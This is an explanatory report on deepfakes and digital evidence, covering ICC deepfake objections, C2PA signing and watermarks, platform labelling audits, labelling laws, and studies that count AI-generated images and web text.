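The International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and similar offences, often has to rely on videos from people it will never meet, because whoever filmed an atrocity may be dead, in hiding or one of the perpetrators. In 2017 it issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, in a case that centred on videos from social media. By the time investigators find a clip, messaging apps may have removed the data showing when and where it was filmed.

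For each file they collect, investigators usually calculate a *hash*, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. Dashti (2026), in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court*, points out that a hash and careful records can show that nobody has altered a file since its collection, but not that it was authentic when somebody first uploaded it. A file faked before collection could still have a matching hash and complete records from then on.

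The court therefore has to rely less on a witness who vouches for the video than Cheng suggests, and more on whether the video fits other evidence, such as satellite images, weather records, phone data and testimony about the same events. Journalists check videos in much the same way, and in both cases the method works less well for videos of private events.

Dashti uses the term *synthetic doubt* for an objection that a digital item may be AI-generated or manipulated. The court has not yet ruled on a deepfake objection, so his proposal for handling one is untested. The party offering the item would first explain where it came from and how investigators preserved it, giving more detail if the case depends on the item. The objector would then have to give a concrete reason for doubting that particular item. If the reason was good enough, the judges could order disclosure of the original file,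 hear experts, give the item less weight or exclude it.

The second stage could conflict with the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, which protects an accused person from any reversal of the burden of proof and from any "onus of rebuttal". Dashti argues that his proposal respects these protections because the accused would only have to explain a doubt, not prove it. An accused person whose objection failed could still argue that the video deserved little weight, and the prosecution would still have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Dashti compares the requirement to the court's existing rule that the defence must give notice of an alibi.

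Dashti's test would be easier for an accused person to satisfy than the American draft, which requires evidence of fabrication. A platform label that contradicts the prosecution's account of a video's origin could be enough, but a lack of provenance data would not be, since most witnesses in war zones use ordinary phones. He also says that judges should not reject an objection as too vague if the other side holds the files needed to make it specific. This matters because forensic examination can be expensive and slow, and defence teams often have much less money than prosecutors.

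The proposal still helps least against a very good fake, because the defence lawyer may find none of the inconsistencies that poor fakes contain and be able to dispute only what the recording shows. Her client would then need independent evidence that the event did not happen, such as phone records placing him in another town that day.

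## Whether marking pictures at the source can restore trust

Judges, journalists and other viewers could more easily decide whether to trust a picture if its file carried a reliable record of how it was made. Companies are trying to provide such records both by marking synthetic pictures and by certifying what a camera recorded.

### Marking synthetic pictures

A generator can mark synthetic pictures by adding provenance data, a watermark or both to each file it makes. A platform then checks uploaded files for the mark and labels those that have it, for example as "AI-generated".

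Provenance data is stored in the same file as the picture. The main industry format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose participants include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A C2PA record can list which program or camera made the file, when, and what edits came later. The program calculates a hash of the picture and the record, then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a digital signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check should fail if someone has changed the picture or the record. A certificate identifies the key's owner, as it does for a secure website.

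The signature doesn't stop anyone from deleting the whole record. Screenshots and most uploads remove that record, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

A hidden watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. The generator changes many pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but a matching decoder can find. Google's version, SynthID, also appears in files from OpenAI and Runway. But a public decoder helps forgers, who can keep altering a picture and testing it until the decoder no longer finds the watermark.

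*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), recommends combining watermarks with signed records. The watermark would contain an identifier linked to a stored copy of the signed record, so people could recover the record if a platform removed it.

A valid mark is good evidence that a generator produced or edited the file, but not that the scene is false. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a mayor taking an envelope could use an AI tool to change just the curtains. The new file would then be correctly marked as altered by AI. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attacks for tricks that make authentic pictures look synthetic or synthetic ones look authentic. They suggest that checking tools should show which part of a picture was edited.

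A missing mark is only weak evidence that a picture is genuine. The picture may come from a camera, from an open model whose user switched marking off, or from a commercial generator, with the mark removed afterwards. If platforms labelled a third of the fakes in the earlier mayor example, a viewer of an unlabelled picture should be 62% sure of the mayor's guilt, up from 53%. If they labelled only a tenth, because most forgers had removed the marks, she should be 55% sure.

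### How often platforms show a label

In an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube published in September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for posts with words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and experts examined a sample. The experts identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14, about a third, carried a platform's AI label. With so few deepfakes, the true share could easily be anywhere from 20% to 47%.

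The experts flagged only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they probably missed the most convincing deepfakes. Five posts in which they found no such signs carried a platform label, which suggests that marks sometimes reveal what careful viewers can't see.

To test the platforms directly, the researchers also used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, then uploaded them from new accounts without trying to hide their origin. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table also shows how many of the AI labels in a much larger set of posts were visible without opening the description.

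| Platform | Test uploads labelled | AI labels visible at once |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 82% |

The platforms missed many detectable marks. Free checking tools found AI signals in 15 of the 17 files, but the files from Google's Gemini were the only ones that every platform labelled. TikTok and YouTube labelled none of OpenAI's files, although the files carried both C2PA data and a watermark.

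When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could detect. Someone who saves a synthetic video from one platform and posts it on another may therefore remove its provenance data without meaning to.

Labelling seems to be improving. Instagram labelled 82% of AI-made uploads in the test by Rijsbosch and colleagues, compared with 14% in an earlier test they cite, though the two tests used different tools. Neither test involved anyone trying to avoid a label, as a forger with a political motive would.

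### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. People or organizations that use such systems to make deepfakes must visibly disclose that the result is artificial.

These duties began on 2 August 2026, but a late amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to *Always read the label*, a note from the law firm Reed Smith. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, states that the extension did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) confirms that the grace period has ended. A company that doesn't mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

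The audit took place before that deadline, so more files may carry marks now. Labelling rates may still not rise much, since nearly all the test files already had marks and the platforms often failed to act on them. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels among the measures that large platforms can take against serious risks to society, but does not directly require them.

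The disclosure duty also does not apply to people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this exemption could cover a large share of social media users. Someone who makes and posts a fake bribery video for his own amusement may have no duty under the AI Act to disclose that it is fake, though other laws could still apply.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require AI generators to add visible labels to material that could mislead the public and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must check the metadata and tell users what they find. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers to embed hidden disclosures and offer a free checking tool. A 2025 amendment extends the law to large platforms from 2027 and, from 2028, requires makers of new cameras and phones to let users include provenance data in what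 they record.

### How labels affect other pictures

Labels also affect how people judge pictures that don't have them. When only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible. Psychologists call this the *implied truth effect*, and it persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy, according to the research summary in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026).

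*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study, tested AI labels on images in posts that made true or false claims. As intended, the labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with synthetic images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled synthetic ones (summarized in *Unspectacular Feed*, 2026).

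The increase in belief in false claims paired with human-made images is particularly worrying because miscaptioned pictures have no AI mark for a platform to find. If users treat a missing label as a sign of truth, better labelling of deepfakes could make miscaptioning, an older kind of deception, more effective.

Labelling some fakes justifies only very slightly more trust in unlabelled pictures. In a feed of 1,000 clips, ten of them fake, labelling a third of the fakes should raise a viewer's confidence that an unlabelled clip is genuine from 99.0% to about 99.3%.

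The lower belief in true claims hurts publishers who use AI openly and for good reasons. A newspaper might replace a photograph of an abuse survivor with a synthetic picture to protect her identity. *Unspectacular Feed* describes a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better when a news organization said it had used AI to protect privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave a plain disclaimer. All the synthetic images still reduced trust in the organization compared with photographs. Posts with AI labels can also attract less engagement, which gives their makers a reason not to disclose that they used AI.

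Different wording could help, since a label can either describe how somebody made a picture or warn that it may mislead. Research by Wittenberg and others found that both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that only mentioned AI did little to discourage people from engaging with them. A warning about harm discourages engagement more, but somebody first has to establish that the post is misleading, which software can't determine from a watermark. Even with a warning, a deepfake still influences people to some extent, as the experiments on bribery and hit-and-run accusations showed.

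### Signing what a camera records

Certifying genuine recordings mainly helps defend them against false claims of fakery. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS and its partners began building tools for this about fifteen years ago, when people were claiming that real footage from places such as Syria was fake.

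A C2PA camera signs each file when it takes the picture. If a photographer later crops the picture, compatible editing software adds the change to the file's record and signs it again. A viewer can then check the record in a tool such as Google Photos, which shows it under the heading "How this was made".

Leica sold the first consumer camera that signs its pictures, the M11-P, in October 2023. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach C2PA records to every photo from their standard camera app (Lynch and Hanna, 2025, *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*). Canon began offering news organizations a system for two of its professional models in May 2026, first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa (Canon, 2026). Apple followed in September with a signing mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. The range of models available is a poor guide to how many signed pictures people take, especially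 when a photographer has to switch signing on.

The C2PA system has serious security problems. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Nikon Z6 III that somebody had used to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one Adobe tool still reported the image's signature as valid. Another approved tool reported it as invalid, and neither reported the revocation.

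The researchers could also replace the trusted timestamp on a signed file without detection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data outside the signed part of the file, so the researchers inserted false data, and a checking tool displayed it. Signatures can also stop working too soon. A picture from an Arizona state government trial passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues think C2PA is promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

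Apple's system tries to avoid some of these problems by signing earlier. The photographer switches to a special mode, which restarts the camera so that its software cannot alter the pixels. The sensor signs the raw data before it reaches the rest of the phone, using a secret key that never leaves the sensor. Gregory compares the result to a film negative. If the photographer wants a viewable picture, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed and add Apple's own signature. People can compare this reference image with an edited version to see what changed.

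The phone also collects evidence of when it took the picture. It gets a signed time from Apple about every 15 minutes on average, and another after taking the picture, so it must have taken the picture between those two times. According to Apple (2026), the interval depends on the network, so a witness with no connection all day might be able to prove only that she took the picture sometime that day.

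### What a signature leaves open

Even a perfect signature shows only that a particular kind of device recorded something. Young and colleagues write that valid provenance data "is not proof that the content is true". A signing camera would have certified the photographs of cardboard fairies that fooled Conan Doyle. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026), which proposes a hardware signing system, acknowledges that staged scenes shot with an unmodified camera would also pass the system's checks.

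A forger could also display a deepfake on a good screen and photograph it with a signing phone. Developers raised this objection soon after Apple published its design (InfoQ, *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor*, 2026). Apple checks whether the raw data looks like it came from one of its sensors, and it can revoke all the images from a suspicious sensor. But Gregory notes that Apple does not say in its technical paper whether these checks are designed to detect photographs of screens.

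Signatures help more with false captions. A reliable timestamp from 2020 would expose an old flood photograph posted as today's. But Apple's system does not rely on location, so a photograph of today's flood in one town would still pass as a photograph of a flood in another.

### Witnesses without a signing camera

If signing becomes common, people who can't sign their pictures may find it harder to be believed. The mayor example shows how this could happen. In that example, forgers make an unsigned fake for 5% of the false rumours. Suppose they manage a signed fake, perhaps by photographing a screen, for only 0.1%.

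| Share of genuine pictures that carry a signature | Belief after a signed picture | Belief after an unsigned picture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 50% |
| 50% | 97% | 36% |
| 90% | 98% | 10% |

In the bottom row, a signed picture is almost as convincing as any picture was before forgery became easy. An unsigned picture has no value as evidence, because it leaves the viewer's belief at 10%, where it started. Viewers have good reason to discount unsigned pictures, since most now come from forgers. But an honest witness whose phone is too old to sign pictures can no longer use them to support her account.

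The first dilemma in WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) is who might be excluded by systems that mark pictures at the source. Price is one barrier, since the cheapest iPhone with Apple's signing mode costs $1,199. Apple (2026) also announced that the mode would not be available in China at first and that people in the EU would be able to view signed images but not take them. Because users have to choose the mode before taking a picture, a bystander who suddenly sees an assault will probably use the ordinary camera.

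Signing can also endanger the photographer. If every camera has its own key, anyone who links one picture to her can identify her other pictures from the same camera. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) discusses giving many cameras the same key, which would protect her better. But if someone stole that key, people would have to stop trusting pictures from all those cameras.

Some photographers need to hide their identity even from the organization that publishes their work. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, imagines a photographer who documents human rights abuses for a news agency. The agency wants to confirm that she works for it without being able to tell which photographer she is, so that no government can force it to name her. Paquin considers methods ranging from pseudonyms to full anonymity.

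Apple puts the same signature on every reference image, so outsiders should not be able to tell whether two of them came from one phone. Rini valued bystander videos of police violence partly because viewers did not need to know or trust the person filming, and this kind of signature would preserve that advantage. But Apple describes the feature as a mode for photographs, while much of what Rini had in mind is video. The protection also depends on Apple's servers working as the company says.

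Other systems may reveal more. WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design* (July 2026) describes seven scenarios in which provenance systems could expose people's identities, build profiles of their behaviour or help others watch them.

Viewers can limit the harm to people whose cameras don't sign pictures by considering how common signing is where a picture comes from. If an unsigned picture of a town's mayor would leave viewers 53% sure of her guilt when nobody there signs pictures, it should leave them 52% sure when one in fifty genuine pictures from the town is signed. Platforms could make this harder by showing a badge on signed pictures and nothing on the rest, since users would notice that the badge was missing but not know why.

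## What has been counted so far

The share assumed above for an ordinary feed, ten fakes in every 1,000 clips, is invented. There is no good figure for the share of synthetic pictures on the whole web. Researchers, fact-checkers and companies have counted them in much narrower sets, such as misleading posts on one platform or the first 500 videos shown to a new account. The shares they found range from about 0.02% to 59%.

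### Misleading posts on X

The largest recent count covers posts on X that volunteers considered misleading. Chrysidis and colleagues started with about 1.8 million Community Notes written between January 2021 and January 2026. They kept the notes that contained words such as "photo" or "footage" and downloaded the posts that were still available. This gave them 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for videos. They sorted the pairs using keywords in the notes and a vision-language model.

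| What the post contained | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned genuine picture | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited picture | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated picture | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Miscaptioned pictures outnumbered AI-generated ones by almost four to one among images and six to one among videos.

Some of these posts may not have been misleading. X shows a note publicly only if volunteers who usually disagree both rate it as helpful, and only about 30% of the posts had a note that volunteers agreed was either helpful or unhelpful. A post with several notes is counted several times, and miscaptioned posts attract slightly more notes. Correcting for this would raise the AI share of videos from 12.8% to about 15% and barely change the share for images.

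The boundary between the last two categories is also unclear. Someone who used an AI tool to add a weapon to a real photograph made a deepfake, but the picture may have been counted as edited. If every edited image and video were a deepfake, which is very unlikely, the deepfake share would be about 40% for images and 22% for videos.

The number of AI-generated images in the five-year dataset rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 5,520 in 2025. The expansion of Community Notes over this period can't explain the whole increase, because the number of notes about edited images stayed fairly stable. Notes about AI-generated videos jumped after the public release of the popular video generators Sora 2, from OpenAI, and Veo 3.1, from Google.

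### Whether AI-generated posts spread further

Chrysidis and colleagues also measured which posts went viral, meaning that their combined likes, reposts and replies were in the top 1% for that month. They divided each category's share of viral posts by its share of all posts in the dataset. A result of 1 means the category is as common among viral posts as in the dataset overall.

AI-generated images scored 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25, while miscaptioned images scored 0.91 and miscaptioned videos 0.97. Multiplying 16.3% by 1.56 suggests that about a quarter of the viral images were AI-generated. The same calculation gives about 55% for miscaptioned images, so they were still more than twice as common among viral images. Both percentages are rough because the scores average monthly values based on few viral posts.

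These scores don't show that a picture spreads further because AI made it. The dataset includes only posts that somebody wrote a note about, and volunteers take longer to write the first note on AI-generated images. They may tend to notice an AI-generated picture only after it has become popular, in which case the ones that spread less would be missing from the data. AI-generated posts also got a larger share of their engagement from likes, while miscaptioned ones got a larger share from replies and reposts. People may like a striking picture without believing it is real.

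### What fact-checkers find

Professional fact-checks provide a longer history. *AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a project by Google and several fact-checking organizations, used human raters to classify the claims in 135,838 English-language fact-checks published up to November 2023. By then, about 80% of the claims relied on a picture, video or sound recording.

AI-generated images were rare in these fact-checks until spring 2023, although people had worried about them since the late 2010s. By November they had become nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. But false context, which includes false captions, was the most common kind of manipulation throughout. In most of these cases, the false claim was written in the image, so people who shared the image passed on the claim without having to write anything.

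Fact-checkers can't check everything, so their choices affect the figures. Dufour and colleagues measured this with a jokingly named "Hype Index", the average number of fact-checks per image. For AI-generated images, it rose sharply in early 2023, when a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral and many organizations debunked it. It soon fell back to about the level for ordinary edits. Dufour and colleagues removed duplicates before counting images, so the extra attention did not directly inflate their totals. They may have missed some AI-generated images, because raters recorded AI only if the fact-check mentioned it.

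Newer figures from Europe are higher than these early ones. *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026), a briefing from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), covers 1,605 articles that 38 fact-checking organizations published in December 2025. According to EDMO, 252 of them, about 16%, dealt with material made or altered with AI, a record at the time. *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks.

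The difference between 16% and nearly a quarter is not good evidence of growth, because the figures come from different organizations with different workloads. Both are shares of all fact-checks, including checks of written and spoken claims, so the AI share among checks of pictures could be considerably higher. But if ten organizations debunk the same fake, it can count ten times in EDMO's total.

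Full Fact and the University of Westminster studied 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items that people had seen tens of millions of times in total.

### Search results

Many of the pictures people see are never fact-checked, so some researchers have examined what platforms show to ordinary users. For their audit of AI labels, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 400 posts from four platforms in late August 2026, using keywords linked to risks for society. At least two experts examined each post, and 43 of the posts (11%) were found to be deepfakes. With a sample of this size, the true share for such searches could easily be between 8% and 14%.

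Their coding rules required clear signs of manipulation, which probably makes this figure too low. But once the experts had found such signs, they asked whether the post could pass as authentic to someone with weak digital skills who watched it once at normal speed. That test is easy to pass, and they would have counted fewer deepfakes with a stricter one.

The choice of keywords mattered even more. The researchers found another 100 posts by searching for terms such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", and 32 of these were deepfakes. Across all 500 posts, the experts judged 177 to be wholly or partly generated or manipulated, but only 75 of these were deepfakes. Most of the others were graphics or scenes that could not be mistaken for a real recording.

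Of the 59 deepfake posts with view counts, half had at least 160,000 views. This median covers deepfakes from both sets of keywords, so it doesn't apply specifically to the 43. The average was about 8 million because a few posts had enormous audiences. Together, these figures imply that the less popular half received only about 1% of all the views. A count of deepfakes that ignores views therefore doesn't measure how widely they were seen.

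These view counts do not show that deepfakes are more popular than other posts. Platforms tend to recommend posts that are already popular, so authentic posts from the same searches may have had just as many views.

An earlier audit found a higher share of AI content on TikTok. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Two people coded each post without seeing its caption or any AI label. On TikTok, 344 of 1,410 results, or about a quarter, were wholly or partly synthetic. On Instagram, the counts in the report's table add up to 19 of 690, or just under 3%, but the text gives about 4.9%.

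The TikTok share probably can't be extended to other topics. Stanusch and colleagues chose some hashtags partly because AI-generated pictures on those subjects had already gone viral. They also counted a video again each time it appeared under another hashtag or in another country, and about 31% of the TikTok results were duplicates.

Over 80% of the AI content was photorealistic, but much of it, such as videos of politicians as toddlers, would not have fooled anyone. Other videos became misleading only when reposted. One YouTube channel specialized in AI-generated explosions and disclosed how it made them, but someone reposted one of its clips on TikTok as real footage from Iran. Both copies would count as synthetic in this audit, although only the TikTok copy came with a false claim.

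### The feeds of new accounts

The highest figure comes from Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*. Kapwing, which sells video-editing tools, opened a new TikTok account and classified the first 500 videos it received. The company judged 294 of them (59%) to be "AI slop", meaning careless, low-quality AI content made to attract views or influence opinion. In an earlier test on YouTube Shorts, 104 of 500 videos (21%) were AI-generated.

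Kapwing's figures are a poor guide to the number of deepfakes. Slop includes cartoons, and Kapwing also counted compilations with AI-written scripts and AI voices, even if the pictures were genuine. A convincing deepfake of a politician might not count, since it would be neither careless nor obviously synthetic. Each test used only one account. TikTok adjusts what it shows to a user's location, language and behaviour, so a second new account could have received a very different 500 videos.

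Kapwing also checked 10,742 TikTok videos under popular tags in 20 categories. Slop made up 57.4% of the videos in the children's category but 1.3% of those about fashion. Because the share varied so widely on one platform, with the same company doing the judging, it is very risky to apply one figure to anything else. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* suggests that the 21% from YouTube Shorts probably holds for all short-video platforms, including TikTok, but Kapwing's own test on TikTok gave a figure almost three times as high.

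### Profile pictures

The lowest figures come from studies of profile pictures on Twitter (now X). For *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) randomly sampled 254,275 users who posted on 1 June 2023. They looked for faces made by generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that always put the eyes in nearly the same position.

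Software first picked out the 1,181 profile pictures with eyes close to that position. Two of the researchers then inspected each one and agreed that 54 were very likely GAN faces and that 113 were at least likely to be, which gives a share of between 0.021% and 0.044%. Counting every picture the software selected would have given 0.46%, at least ten times as high.

Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, found a similar share, 0.052% of nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures. The two results support each other, but they are weak evidence about late 2026, because the eye-position test works only for GAN faces and most current generators do not place eyes so predictably. Even a tiny share can represent many accounts. Yang, Singh and Menczer estimate that at least 8,500 to 17,900 accounts active on a given day used such faces.

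### Why the figures cannot be combined

The table brings together the main counts. Each percentage is a share of the set in the first column.

| What was sampled | Who or what judged it | What counted | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images on X with a note calling the post misleading, 2021–2026 | Keywords and an AI model | AI-generated | 16.3% | Chrysidis and colleagues |
| Videos on X with such a note, 2021–2026 | Keywords and an AI model | AI-generated | 12.8% | Chrysidis and colleagues |
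| 1,605 European fact-checks, December 2025 | Fact-checkers | Made or altered with AI | 16% | EDMO |
| One British charity's fact-checks, 2026 | Fact-checkers | AI-generated false content | Nearly 25% | Full Fact |
| 400 posts found with risk keywords, August 2026 | Experts | Deepfakes | 11% | Rijsbosch and colleagues |
| 100 posts found with AI keywords, August 2026 | Experts | Deepfakes | 32% | Rijsbosch and colleagues |
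| Top TikTok search results, June 2025 | Two coders | Wholly or partly synthetic | About 25% | Stanusch and colleagues |
| Top Instagram search results, June 2025 | Two coders | Wholly or partly synthetic | 3–5% | Stanusch and colleagues |
| First 500 videos on a new TikTok account, May 2026 | Company staff | "AI slop" | 59% | Kapwing |
| 254,275 Twitter accounts, June 2023 | Software, then two researchers | GAN faces | 0.02–0.04% | Yang, Singh and Menczer |

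Averaging these figures would be meaningless, because they are shares of different things. Suppose people post a million pictures on a platform, of which 200,000 are synthetic, mostly cartoons and decorations. Volunteers write notes on 1,000 misleading posts, 160 of which contain synthetic pictures. Synthetic pictures then make up 20% of all pictures and appear in 16% of the misleading posts with notes. If people posted twice as many AI cartoons the next year, the first figure would rise sharply, while the second might not change.

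None of the samples represents all the pictures online. Researchers chose particular platforms, languages and search terms, and did not look at private messages or most ordinary websites. The counts also come from different years, and generators have improved a great deal since the earliest counts.

Very large totals can be misleading too. When platforms restrict a post, EU law requires them to report the decision to a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) found about 118 million reports from Facebook and 31 million from Instagram on content tagged as "synthetic media". These are numbers of reports, not of separate pictures, and a platform may have restricted a post for reasons unrelated to AI. Companies also differ in whether they use the tag. Of the four platforms Rijsbosch and colleagues studied, only Instagram and X seem to use it. According to Kapwing, TikTok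 had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but these would not show up under the tag.

According to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, the deepfake expert Hany Farid thinks about half of the widely viewed material online is fake. Farid has seen far more fakes than most people, so his guess deserves some weight, but it is not a count. "Fake" could also include edited and miscaptioned pictures. None of the counts in the table covers the most viewed content across the internet, so they neither confirm nor refute his estimate.

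### Why most misleading pictures are still genuine

Miscaptioned pictures clearly outnumber AI-generated ones on X, and false context was also the most common kind of manipulation in the older fact-checks. This is good evidence that deepfakes were not the main way pictures misled people up to 2025. Anyone can find an old photograph of a flood and write a new caption in a minute, without an AI generator.

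The gap may be smaller than it looks, because miscaptioned pictures are easier to expose. A volunteer who finds the original photograph has more or less proved that the caption is false, but a deepfake made from scratch has no original to find. If volunteers caught every miscaptioned picture, they would have to have missed 73% of the AI-generated images and 83% of the AI-generated videos for the true numbers to be equal. They could have missed that many, since viewers and detectors do miss a large share of realistic fakes. But volunteers surely missed many miscaptioned pictures too, so miscaptioned pictures probably were more common.

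The gap is probably also narrower now than in the five-year totals. The data from X end in January 2026, when AI-generated pictures were increasing quickly and generators were becoming cheaper and better. The AI share of misleading posts from late 2026 alone would probably be higher, but we can't tell from the figures above by how much.

How much harm deepfakes add depends on what people would have posted without them. Dufour and colleagues found that the share of false claims relying on images did not increase when AI-generated images became common in 2023, as we would expect if people were using AI instead of Photoshop or old photographs. This is weak evidence, however, because fact-checkers can check only so many claims and were giving more of their attention to video at the time.

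EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) lists the five false stories that spread most widely in Europe in September. One consisted of AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet, and another included some AI-generated content about Ukrainian conscription. Old footage could probably have worked nearly as well for the flood story, but it could rarely replace a fake picture of a mayor taking a bribe.

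Counts that sort pictures only by how they were made do not show whether a genuine picture with a false caption could have supported the same claim as a deepfake. Researchers could record this for each deepfake. A few deepfakes with no such substitute could matter more than thousands of synthetic pictures of floods that genuine photographs could have replaced.

None of these studies counts the genuine pictures that people wrongly reject. The dataset from X may even include some of them as fakes, because Chrysidis and colleagues relied partly on volunteers' notes to classify the images. If a volunteer mistakenly called an authentic photograph AI-generated, it could have ended up in that category.

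## How a web-scale study of synthetic images and video would work

To get a better figure, researchers would have to draw pictures at random from a clearly defined set and measure how often their labels are wrong. Adam Visokay, Soumyakanti Pan and colleagues did this for text in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, published in October 2026, and much of their method would work for pictures too.

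### How researchers counted AI text

Visokay and colleagues sampled pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that scans the public web about once a month. Each scan has an index of its pages, so researchers can sample them with known probabilities. The team used 71 scans from January 2019 to August 2026 and analysed about 5.1 million pages, each with at least 500 characters of text.

Most websites are obscure, so a simple random sample would include few pages from the best-connected ones. The researchers therefore sorted sites into six groups by PageRank, a score based on how many other sites link to a site and how well connected those sites are. They took every site in the top group, about 900 per scan, and a random sample from each of the other groups. They weighted the results by the number of web pages in each group, so that the extra pages from well-connected sites did not distort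 the total.

The team used two detectors. Open Pangram learned from labelled examples of human and AI text, while Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to language models. To find the false positive rates, they ran both on 30 scans from before 2022, when there was so little AI text online that nearly every flag had to be a mistake. They had set Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human writing in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of the old web pages in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

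Old pages can't show how much AI text a detector catches, so the researchers measured true positive rates on collections of known AI text. They left out collections that overlapped with a detector's training data, which lowered Open Pangram's measured rate for fully AI-generated English text from 90% to about 73%.

A Bayesian model then assigned probabilities to different combinations of AI share and error rates, based on how well each combination fitted the flags and the test results. It estimated that 23.6% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4% that takes into account uncertainty about the detectors.

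The true uncertainty is larger than this interval. If a detector flags more pages in 2026 than in 2021, there may be more AI text, or the detector may be making more mistakes on human text. The researchers assumed that error rates had changed only once, after the last of the old scans. In a small pilot, when they let the false positive rate drift gradually, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how freely the rate could drift. Assuming no change gave 27.7% but fitted the data much worse. "About a quarter" is a reasonable summary, but the estimate isn't accurate to within one percentage point.

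### Why another count was so much lower

The Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. It also sampled Common Crawl and used Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues estimated 32.8% for English-only pages a month later, more than three times as high.

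Much of the difference comes from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues excluded the 42% of captures with too little usable text, such as login pages. They calculate that the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English-language captures with those pages included. Pew's 10% is below this range, though they write that the range "brackets" it. Part of the gap therefore remains unexplained, and the teams' different thresholds for flagging a page may account for some of it.

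Pew's figure is the share of pages flagged, uncorrected for false positives or false negatives. It also depends heavily on the age of the pages. The software flagged 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but according to Pew Research Center, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random subset. Researchers counting synthetic pictures would also have to choose between studying all pictures online and only those posted recently, because old photographs would keep the synthetic share of all pictures low for years.

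### Deciding what counts as synthetic

Labellers need definitions that they can apply to a real picture. Four classes would cover most cases.

| Class | Example | Synthetic? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | A street scene made from a written prompt | Yes |
| Edited with AI | A photograph to which someone has added a weapon | Yes, if the edit changes what the picture shows |
| Phone-processed | Several exposures that a phone merged and sharpened | No, unless the phone invented part of the scene |
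| Authentic | An ordinary photograph, perhaps cropped or brightened | No |

Phone-processed pictures need their own class because some phones use generative models to fill in detail at high zoom. If the software generates the digits on a distant number plate, the photograph is poor evidence of the number, even though the photographer changed nothing. Counting these pictures separately would show how much they contribute to the total.

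The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing the badge on a soldier's uniform may alter less than 1% of the picture but reverse what the picture seems to prove. Labellers should instead ask whether the edit changes who or what appears in the picture, or where and when the scene seems to take place. They should also record whether a synthetic picture could pass for a genuine recording, since otherwise the study would count cartoons together with deepfakes.

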